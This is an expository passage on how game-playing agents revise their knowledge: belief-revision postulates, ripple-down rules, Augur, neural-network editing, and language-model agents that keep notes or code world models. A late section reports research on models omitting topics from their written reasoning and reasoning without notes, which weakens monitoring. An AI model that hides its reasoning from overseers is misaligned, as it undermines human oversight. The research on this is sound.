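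Apeldoorn writes that the journal article with Dockhorn gives "intuitions" for checking the algorithm against "an adapted version" of the basic postulates. This is a more modest claim than a proof. Some adaptation is unavoidable, because the postulates describe sets of logical sentences, whereas an HKB consists of weighted rules. One way to apply them is to treat the base's predictions for all complete states as its beliefs. Two beliefs then contradict each other if they predict different results for the same state and action. On this reading, the six basic postulates turn out as follows:

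| Postulate | In plain words | HKB revision |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. | Holds by definition |
| Success | The agent believes the new information. | Holds if the new rule names every sensor value |
| Inclusion | The agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new information together. | Holds trivially |
| Vacuity | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent simply adds it. | Holds trivially |
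| Consistency | The revised beliefs don't contradict each other, unless the new information contradicts itself. | Can fail if rules are tied |
| Extensionality | Two ways of saying the same thing have the same effect. | Holds because of the input format |

Closure holds because the beliefs are defined as whatever the reasoning procedure returns. Extensionality holds because the input is always a set of sensor values, an action and a result, so the same input can't be worded in different ways.

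Inclusion and Vacuity are easy to satisfy for a base whose default covers every question. If the result matches the prediction, the algorithm changes nothing, as Vacuity requires. If it doesn't, the new information contradicts the base, and Inclusion rules nothing out because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

Success and Consistency are harder to satisfy. A new rule on the lowest level is sure to take effect if its premise includes the value of every sensor, because no other rule on that level can match the same state and action. But the agent built its knowledge bases for Butterflies by merging smaller ones, whose rules each mention only one neighbouring cell. Two rules on the lowest level could therefore match the same situation, and the old rule would override the new one if it had the higher weight. Consistency can fail because the algorithm repairs only the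 state that the agent has just left, so tied rules elsewhere in the base can continue to predict different results.

Satisfying all six basic postulates would guarantee little about how much knowledge an agent keeps. An agent that forgot everything else whenever an observation contradicted its beliefs would also satisfy them. The HKB algorithm preserves far more than the postulates require.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six, since an agent may reasonably refuse to believe some things. In a game, the agent sees the result for itself, but the result may be a fluke. Suppose a butterfly slips away one time in ten and earns nothing. Whenever the agent returns to the same state, the algorithm will have made the base predict whatever happened there last time. The prediction is wrong whenever two successive results differ, which has a probability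 of

2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18

The original rule would have been wrong only 10 per cent of the time if the algorithm had left it alone.

Logicians have also developed forms of revision that can reject new information. In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent's core beliefs cannot change. For example, a game designer could protect the rule that trees block the way. For rules that might change, it would make more sense to wait for several failures before revising.

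### The price of exact exceptions

Suppose butterflies become worth three points instead of two. For the upward direction, a person would edit one rule, so that moving up onto a butterfly now earns three points. The algorithm instead adds an exception for each state in which it notices the change. How many it needs depends on how much of the state each exception includes. With ten types of object and four orientations, the figures for the upward direction are:

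| Premise of the corrected rule | Rules needed | States covered by each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly above, action Up | 1 | 4,000 |
| The same, plus the fairy's orientation | Up to 4 | 1,000 |
| The same, plus the other three neighbours | Up to 4,000 | 1 |

Apeldoorn's worked example corresponds to the middle row, since it describes the state by the object above the fairy and her orientation. Orientation plays no role in Butterflies and always has the same neutral value, so one exception per direction is enough. However, the exception applies to 1,000 combinations of neighbours and orientation, of which the agent has seen only one. If the extra point came from a flower on the fairy's left, the prediction will be wrong wherever there is no flower there.

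An exception that names all four neighbours can't cause such side effects, but the agent learns nothing from it about other states, so it will repeat its mistake in each new combination of neighbours. This hardly matters if butterflies are worth more than expected, but if they now subtract a point, the fairy will keep walking into them.

Apeldoorn concedes that adding an exception may seem cumbersome when one could replace the general rule, but defends the choice. The fairy's orientation might matter in a later level of the game, for example if she had to face a butterfly to catch it with a net. One observation isn't enough for the algorithm to distinguish a new general rule from a rare exception. InteKRator can in principle revise any level of the knowledge base, but a user who changes a general rule to keep the base short has to accept the risk of side effects.

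The effect of editing a general rule also depends on how the rest of the base is written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the proposal, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't.

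Similarly, the obstacle base and its altered version with the rule "y5 → Right" behave identically until their default is changed. Changing it from Right to Down changes the decision in 36 cells of the original but only 30 of the altered version, where the top row has its own rule.

When two kinds of knowledge base are combined, anyone who updates the result has to decide where a new rule belongs as well as what it should contain. In *Knowledge Engineering and Reasoning with Answer Set Programs and Conditional Belief Bases*, Hahn, Thevapalan and colleagues use an answer set program to describe the possible solutions to a problem and a set of "if A, then plausibly B" rules to identify the good ones. Moving a rule from one part to the other can change the solutions.

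An agent could also let exceptions accumulate and then extract a new, shorter base from its recent experience. It would have to discard or discount records from before the change, or the old value would still be chosen because more records support it. It would also have to know when to start. Apeldoorn leaves open when an agent should revise its rules and when it should rely on learning. For the GVGAI agent, the competition settled the question by separating training from testing.

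### Exceptions written by experts

When a knowledge base built with *ripple-down rules* gives a wrong answer, an expert adds an exception to the rule that produced it. The exception applies only to cases that reach that rule, so it can't change answers from elsewhere in the base. The expert chooses the exception's premise by deciding which features of the case matter, and can therefore write a much more general exception than the HKB algorithm does.

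*Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* traces the method to years of work maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. Experts gave reasons why a judgement was correct rather than explaining how they had reached it, and their reasons varied with the context in which someone asked. According to UNSW's web page *Ripple Down Rules*, an early paper concluded from this that people have to add knowledge one case at a time. The page also describes a pathology laboratory that built more than 16,000 rules for adding clinical comments to patients' test reports.

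Pacific Knowledge Systems sells the method and has logged how its customers use it. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts kept adding rules for years and could add a new one very quickly, regardless of the size or age of the base. This is good evidence that large bases of rules and exceptions can remain manageable, though it doesn't show how often the answers were right. The continued additions also suggest that such a base is never quite finished.

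The method suits cases where the expert can point to a difference that the old rule does not cover, but a change in the game may not provide one. If butterflies earn two points in one level and three in the next, the sensor readings may be the same in both. If the base had a sensor for the level, an expert could add "in level 4, three points". Otherwise, the expert would have to overwrite the old rule. Either way, the expert would have to make the change four times, once for each direction.

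### Finding the fault behind a wrong answer

Adding an exception corrects the rule that gave a wrong answer, but the cause may be elsewhere. For example, if an agent in a dungeon game mistakes an open brown door for a closed one, adding an exception to its rule about searching would only hide the perception error.

Jones and Goel built a system, Augur, that looks for the fault first. It uses their hierarchy of estimates for FreeCiv, with a procedure for checking each estimate once the city exists. When the overall prediction turns out to be wrong, Augur starts at the top of the hierarchy:

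1. Check the estimates directly below the current one.
2. If they were all correct, the fault lies in how the current estimate combines them, so correct that.
3. If any were wrong, repeat the procedure for each of those.

The search ends at the bottom at the latest, where there are only observed facts.

To test Augur, Jones and Goel had an agent build a city at its starting point and predict on every turn whether production would be poor, moderate or good. They compared the hierarchy with a flat table that mapped the observed facts directly to a prediction. Both started with partly wrong knowledge. The table below shows how the number of errors changed during training.

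| Condition | Augur, 175 games | Flat table, 175 games | Flat table, 525 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No city improvements | 24% fewer | 4% more | 1% fewer |
| City improvements allowed | 29% fewer | 7% fewer | 10% fewer |

The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the checks from that of the hierarchy, which also makes learning easier because each estimate depends on only a few others. In further experiments, Jones found that a hierarchy without checks did better than a flat learner, and that adding the checks improved it further. The rules of FreeCiv stayed the same throughout, so the results show that Augur can repair faulty initial knowledge, but not how it copes with a changed game. Jones and Goel acknowledge that they did not reach an extremely low error rate in FreeCiv or in their other real-world tests, on share prices and American football. Augur can correct the contents of the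 hierarchy, but people have to design its structure.

Augur is also less easily misled by flukes than the HKB algorithm. In the FreeCiv tests, it kept a running total of the errors for each table entry, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out, and changed the entry only when the total exceeded five in either direction. An entry that was always one category too low would change after the sixth error, while one that was always two categories too low would change after the third. This also makes the agent slower to react to a real change.

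A forward model HKB already has part of what Augur provides, because every rule predicts something the agent can observe. But it has no way to check its sensors. For the dungeon door, the agent could check simply by trying to walk through it.

### When more rules make an agent slower

Even correct rules can slow an agent down if there are too many of them. Soar is a general architecture for intelligent agents that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s. When a Soar agent doesn't know what to do, it works on the obstacle as a separate problem and stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so it doesn't have to repeat the work next time. But the agent has to compare its rules with the situation repeatedly, and researchers found that some chunks took more time to check than they saved.

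This is known as the utility problem. Steven Minton, who studied it in a planning system called PRODIGY, calculated the value of a learned rule as

utility = average saving · frequency of use − average cost of checking

For example, a rule may save 50 milliseconds each time the agent uses it. If the agent uses it in one decision out of 1,000, the average saving is 0.05 milliseconds per decision. If checking the rule takes 0.1 milliseconds per decision, the agent would be faster without it.

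Chunks were especially slow to check when many combinations of objects could match the variables in their conditions. Later work on Soar reduced the problem by restricting such conditions and finding faster ways to check large numbers of rules.

HKB rules have no variables, so each is quick to check, but 4,000 exceptions could still slow down an agent that plans ahead. If it simulates 1,000 steps before a move and checks every exception at each step, it must make four million checks, possibly within 40 milliseconds. A programmer could avoid most of these checks by indexing the lowest level. If every premise there is a complete state, the agent can look up the current state directly. The index would solve the speed problem, but a person would still have 4,000 exceptions to read.

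### Changing what a neural network knows

A neural network has no separate rule to add or remove. New training changes weights that other predictions also depend on. A very small network shows what can happen. It predicts the change in score when the fairy moves up:

score change = w₁ · butterfly above + w₂ · tree on the left

Each input is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't. The network has correctly learned w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Butterflies then become worth three points, and the first one the fairy catches happens to have a tree on its lower left, next to where she was standing. The prediction is one point too low. Standard training divides the correction equally between the two weights, because both inputs were active. If it corrects the whole error at once, the weights become 2.5 and 0.5.

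| What the fairy sees | Old prediction | New prediction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly and tree | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Butterfly only | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tree only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The correction improves one prediction that the agent hasn't tested and makes another worse. An HKB exception for the exact state would have changed neither. If the network trains on a mixture of all three cases, it will learn the correct weights, 3 and 0. For this reason, engineers often mix old examples into the new training data or retrain the network from scratch, which takes more time and requires them to keep the old data. When Jones and Goel put neural networks inside Augur, the networks also needed a stable mix of examples, so the system had to check every estimate each time, even after a correct prediction.

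A neural network that learns a new task without examples from earlier ones can lose an earlier skill almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), Kirkpatrick and colleagues reduced the problem by making weights important for earlier tasks harder to change. A single network could then learn several Atari games in sequence, although it did not play as well as separate networks trained on one game each.

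Other methods try to edit a single fact in a language model by calculating a small change to some of its weights. A good edit must change whatever depends on the fact and nothing else. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that successive edits made models forget earlier edits and perform worse on other tasks, gradually at first and then abruptly. A newer method, AlphaEdit, limits this damage by allowing only changes that leave a large sample of other knowledge unaffected. In the small network, protecting the prediction for "tree only" would put the whole correction on the butterfly weight, and all three predictions would be right.

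Edits can also change too little. If an edit gives someone a new brother, it should also give that person's sister a new brother. Cohen and colleagues tested for such related changes in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that the editing methods often failed to make them. The best results in their tests came from a simple method that left the weights alone and put the new fact in the model's prompt. An exact HKB exception also misses related changes, since it corrects one state and leaves every related prediction as it was.

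## What do language-model agents gain by keeping written knowledge outside the network?

A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can use a fact added to its prompt without any change to its weights. Many game-playing agents now rely on this by having a language model play the game, write down what it has learned as text, code or a map, and consult these records later. Adding an entry also avoids the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

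*Voyager* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and make tools. When the agent learns a skill, it saves a program for it in a "skill library". Later programs can call earlier ones, so a program for making a pickaxe might begin by running one for collecting wood. The library is hierarchical in the same sense as Wender and Watson's layered agent, since large skills are built from smaller ones. In a new Minecraft world, the agent could use its saved skills to solve unfamiliar tasks, which other methods struggled to do.

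### Writing a game's rules as a program

Voyager's programs store what to do. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write a forward model instead:

1. An agent plays a few games at random and keeps five records of play.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives these records and a description of the rules, and writes a Python program. Its functions list the legal moves, work out the position after a move and award the points.
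3. Automatic tests compare the program's predictions with the records. The language model receives the error messages from failed tests and repairs the program until it passes every test or the limit of 500 attempts runs out.
4. During play, MCTS uses the program to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

The language model finishes its work before the first move, so the program alone determines the predictions, as the HKBs did in Butterflies. Unlike an HKB, the program has no levels of generality, so an exception can appear anywhere in the code.

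To find out what the program adds, Lehrach and colleagues had the agent play against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves and against MCTS with the true rules. The table gives results for five games without hidden information, with 200 matches per opponent. The researchers invented the two variants, so these can't have been in the language model's training data.

| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins and losses against MCTS with the true rules |
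|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5 (the rest draws) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Variant of noughts and crosses | 182 | 0 | 125 and 75 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97 and 103 |
| Variant of chess | 200 | 189 | 67 and 60 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 and 185 |

A player forfeits by making an illegal move or failing to answer properly, and Gemini had no list of legal moves to choose from. The wins in backgammon and the chess variant therefore show mainly that a program can keep track of the legal moves. Connect Four and the noughts-and-crosses variant are better evidence of strong play.

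Even there, Gemini played without either the program or MCTS, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Another experiment helps to separate them. Lehrach and colleagues trained a small neural network by trial and error inside the Connect Four program, then had it play Gemini without search. The network won 92 of 100 games when it moved first but only 2 of 100 when it moved second. Much of the agent's strength in Connect Four must have come from the search.

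The researchers write that neither agent clearly won at any game when both used MCTS, but their detailed results for backgammon contradict this. The program predicted 99.93 per cent of the test transitions correctly but lost 185 of 200 games. The researchers don't explain this result.

Gin rummy was too complicated for the method. After 500 attempts, the program got only about three-quarters of the test transitions right, probably because scoring involves several steps that depend on one another. The agent still beat Gemini by a wide margin because Gemini forfeited almost every game. The agent forfeited 94 per cent of its games against MCTS with the true rules.

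In Hand of War, another game with hidden information, the program was 98 per cent accurate, yet the agent lost to a random player more often than it won. With a different function for guessing what it couldn't see, the agent won 122 of 200 games and lost 52. The weakness was apparently in the original guessing function, not in the rules of the game.

### Rules that the tests never reach

A program can also pass every test and still lose. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) adds a tie-break rule to a small board game. If the game reaches its length limit, the player with more material wins. The rule decides only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program that lacks the rule still gets a perfect score if the rule never comes up in the test games.

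Such a program correctly predicted more than 98 per cent of the positions that a planner considers. Aguilar Martín measured the loss in playing strength using a hand-altered agent that played the same way. It scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the full rules, while two agents with the full rules were about even.

The expected loss from a rule that the tests may miss is

danger = cost in play · (1 − p)^N

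where p is the probability that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of test games. With p = 0.025, five random games miss the rule 88 per cent of the time, and 100 games miss it 8 per cent of the time. The cost in play here is about 9 percentage points, so the expected loss falls from 8 points to less than 1.

The language model correctly translated the rules it received in words, but it failed to infer the missing tie-break rule from play, even when Aguilar Martín added examples chosen to show it. Given the necessary sensors, the top-down HKB algorithm would have reproduced every recorded case of the tie-break, though perhaps with a separate exception for each.

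A single skilled game can be a better test than many random ones. In Beacon, a game Aguilar Martín built for this purpose, a faulty function for inferring hidden information passed all 8,156 checks from random play, but the agent using it then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. A person reading the code could notice a missing rule without any test games, but only if they already knew the rule.

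### Hundreds of small programs

A single program becomes hard to write when many things happen at once, as in most video games. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore had a language model write hundreds of small programs. Each predicts one kind of change, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

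probability of an outcome ∝ p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · p₃^w₃ · …

Here p₁ is the probability the first program assigns to the outcome, w₁ is that program's weight, and ∝ means "proportional to". A program whose condition doesn't hold assigns every outcome the same probability, so it has no influence.

Suppose one program predicts that pressing Left moves the player left, and another predicts that a wall on the left stops the player. Each gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. If the programs have equal weight, the products next to a wall are 0.9 · 0.1 for moving and 0.1 · 0.9 for staying, so both outcomes are equally likely. Doubling the wall program's weight squares its probabilities. The products become 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 · 0.9² = 0.081 for staying, and the model predicts with 90 per cent probability that the player stays. In an HKB, the wall rule would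 win because it is more specific. The weighted model has no levels, and it has to learn from data which program should prevail.

To learn a game, the system starts with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. The language model writes programs to explain the demonstration, and an ordinary optimisation method fits the programs' weights. The system then discards programs with very low weights. It repeats this process as the agent collects more experience.

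Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the agent on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only tested agent to fetch the first key, and it also did so in a rearranged version for which it had no demonstration. A neural network trained by trial and error for 20 million steps failed in both versions. In Pong, the neural network won by 17 points on average after that much training, while the agent with the programs lost by 12. The programs drew on at most 3,000 steps of experience.

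Separate software also helped the agent by turning each picture into a list of objects. The researchers had to adjust this software by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

They also removed the *hard constraints* from the model for Montezuma's Revenge, which uses them alongside its weighted programs to rule out physically impossible scenes. Planning success fell from 5 of 9 attempts to 2 of 9, while the share of frames predicted completely correctly fell only from 31 to 30 per cent. So a model that gets most frames slightly wrong can still be good enough to fetch a key, whereas Aguilar Martín's program lost because of one rule even though it was almost always right.

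Reading the code exposed errors in the models produced by WorldCoder, an earlier method that describes the whole game in one program of fewer than 100 lines. In its version of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fly around the map without restrictions, and some of its programs include bullets, which the game doesn't have. The PoE-World model represents platforms and ladders much better, but it has more than 4,000 lines. Each of its small programs is still easy to read, but to know what happens in a given frame, a reader has to find every program whose condition holds and compare the weights.

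### Notes about Pokémon

In some agents, the language model writes plain text and also chooses the moves. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its language models, describes an agent that plays Pokémon Blue, a long role-playing game. The agent replaces its list of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compresses the summaries again every 1,000 turns. A separate map automatically records each tile the player has explored and how often they have been there.

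The summaries form a hierarchy of detail, describing old events in fewer words than recent ones. The upper level doesn't contain defaults, and a recent note doesn't formally override an old one. If two notes give different destinations for the same door, the language model has to choose between them. Compression can also delete a rare detail that matters later.

The report doesn't measure what happens without the notes, but it shows that the same set-up plays very differently with different Gemini models. Success in Pokémon is therefore weak evidence for any particular way of keeping notes. *Así es Claude Fable* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the language model Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed without help in June 2026. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) tested the speed of several models on Pokémon Blue. The fastest, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, about four times as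 long as the human record.

Other agents divide the store by type of knowledge. The Pokémon-battling agent in *Porimon* (2026) accumulates written experience from one battle to the next but uses a separate calculator to find the exact damage of an attack. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a more general design with separate places for instructions, facts, programs and descriptions of helper agents. This design records why the agent made each change and the intended effect, and it can restore an earlier version. A reader can follow how the agent's written beliefs developed, which a revised HKB shows only if someone saves the old versions.

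### Text or code for unknown games

The clearest comparison of stores of written knowledge comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. The agent has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a language model write each game's rules as a Python program, check it against earlier observations, simplify it and use it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 per cent. That left open which parts of the design had helped, so Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions:

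- *Text*: the agent describes the game in a text file.
- *Code*: it must also maintain a program that models the game.
- *Simplified code*: it also receives regular requests to replace special cases with shared rules.
- *Checked code*: it also receives templates and a tool that replays all its past actions in the program and reports any difference from what really happened.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Code | Simplified code | Checked code |
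|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Checked code performed best every time, but it used roughly two to three times as much computation as text. Unchecked code did worse than text in three of the four rows. Maintaining a program takes effort, and without a check the agent may plan with an incorrect one. A better language model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than how the knowledge was stored.

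The small gaps may be due to chance, because each version played each game only once per row. In one game, checked code scored 4.8 with the strongest setting in the table but 100 with a weaker one. A 95-point swing in one of the 25 games changes the average by almost four points, which is more than the gap between checked code and text in the last row.

Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, at maximum effort completed all 183 levels with either text or checked code, scoring 96 and 99 per cent respectively. The model came out after the games were public, so its training data may include material about them.

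No version of the agent played without notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the text file helps. The agent also kept its conversation throughout each game unless a technical fault interrupted it, so it could look back at earlier messages even if it hadn't copied them to the file. A fair test would remove the file and the conversation separately.

Two features of the design resemble an HKB. When the agent is asked to simplify, it is asked to separate what holds in every level from what is specific to one level. The checked version also lets the agent override the picture its program predicts when it can't explain a detail. This works like an exception, but the tool reports each override as a warning that the agent hasn't understood something. An HKB has no such warning, so its reader can't tell a real exception in the game from one that covers up a missing sensor.

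Researchers have found several kinds of error by reading what agents wrote. Rodionov cites an analysis of 160 records of play by two language models, in which some agents noticed what an action did in one place but never formed the correct general rule. Others assumed that an unfamiliar game worked like one they knew, or completed a level without learning anything that helped in the next. Agents can also persist with a wrong idea. One spent 1,008 actions on a first level for which the human benchmark is 61. Rodionov later began prompting agents in such cases to consider what evidence they may have overlooked.

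### What the notes leave out

A person can read every word in these stores, but the network that writes the notes is still as hard to interpret as before. That network selects what to record, which notes to look up and how to interpret them in a new situation. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which also tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, found that the agents tended to retrieve the notes they had marked as important. If the network marks an important note as unimportant, the agent may not retrieve the correct fact it contains.

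The agent can also act on knowledge that it never wrote down. Rodionov hid the names of the ARC-AGI-3 games from the agents, but a language model might still recognise a game from its pictures. A note that looks like a discovery may then come partly from training. The agent may also have found the information elsewhere, since in earlier versions of Rodionov's test it could identify the game and search the web, or start a second copy and practise without penalty.

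An agent's written record can also omit some of its reasoning. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use this text to check what an agent is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

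AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes or less. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they do this less reliably over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models omit topics without instructions.

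The tests used maths problems, so they don't directly measure planning in games. But a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without notes can probably plan a few moves without them. The Pokémon agent faces boulder puzzles similar to Sokoban, and its designers ask Gemini to solve them by simulating moves mentally. If a future model does this without writing anything, its notes may record that it solved the puzzle but not how, so the agent could have had a plan even if its notes don't contain one.

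### Stores that determine and stores that advise

How much a reader can learn from an agent's written knowledge depends on how the agent uses it. In the system by Lehrach and colleagues, the program alone determines each prediction, so a reader can work out the prediction without knowing why the language model wrote each line. In a Pokémon agent, the language model reads the notes along with the screen and the rest of the prompt, and may follow, misread or ignore them.

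The form of the knowledge doesn't determine whether an agent must follow it or can treat it as advice. The ARC-AGI-3 agents with code have a precise, testable program and are instructed to use it, but nothing forces them to follow its predictions, and the software that runs the experiment doesn't check whether they do.

| Store | What makes the predictions | What chooses the move | What happens if someone edits an entry |
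|---|---|---|---|
| Program by Lehrach and colleagues | The program | MCTS | Predictions change only where the edited code has an effect |
| Small programs by Piriyakulkij and colleagues | The programs and their weights | A planner | Predictions can change wherever the edited program applies, by an amount that depends on the weights |
| Program in the tests by Rodionov | The program if the agent runs it, otherwise the language model | The language model | Perhaps nothing, if the agent doesn't run it |
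| Notes in *Gemini 2.5* | The language model | The language model | Nobody can tell without running the agent again |

Researchers can test whether a note affects an agent's behaviour by editing it, much as they test activations in a chess network. If the note says that red doors need a key, they could change "red" to "blue", restart the agent from the same position and see whether it still looks for a key when it reaches a red door. If it does, the note probably wasn't the reason for its behaviour. They would need to remove other copies of the fact from the conversation and repeat the test several times, because language models often vary their answers.

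A language model that treats its notes as advice can ignore one that is obviously wrong, whereas an agent controlled by the shortened obstacle base will keep trying to go up in the top left corner. Notes can also be vague, and one sentence can cover the door and its ten levers, provided the agent counts the levers correctly.

A program can also stop a plan while leaving the choice of moves to the language model. One tool in Rodionov's tests predicts the result of each planned action, carries out the action and cancels the rest of the plan if the actual result differs from the prediction. This keeps the model from acting on a false assumption for long without noticing. The tool was available to the agents with checked code, but their instructions never mentioned it.
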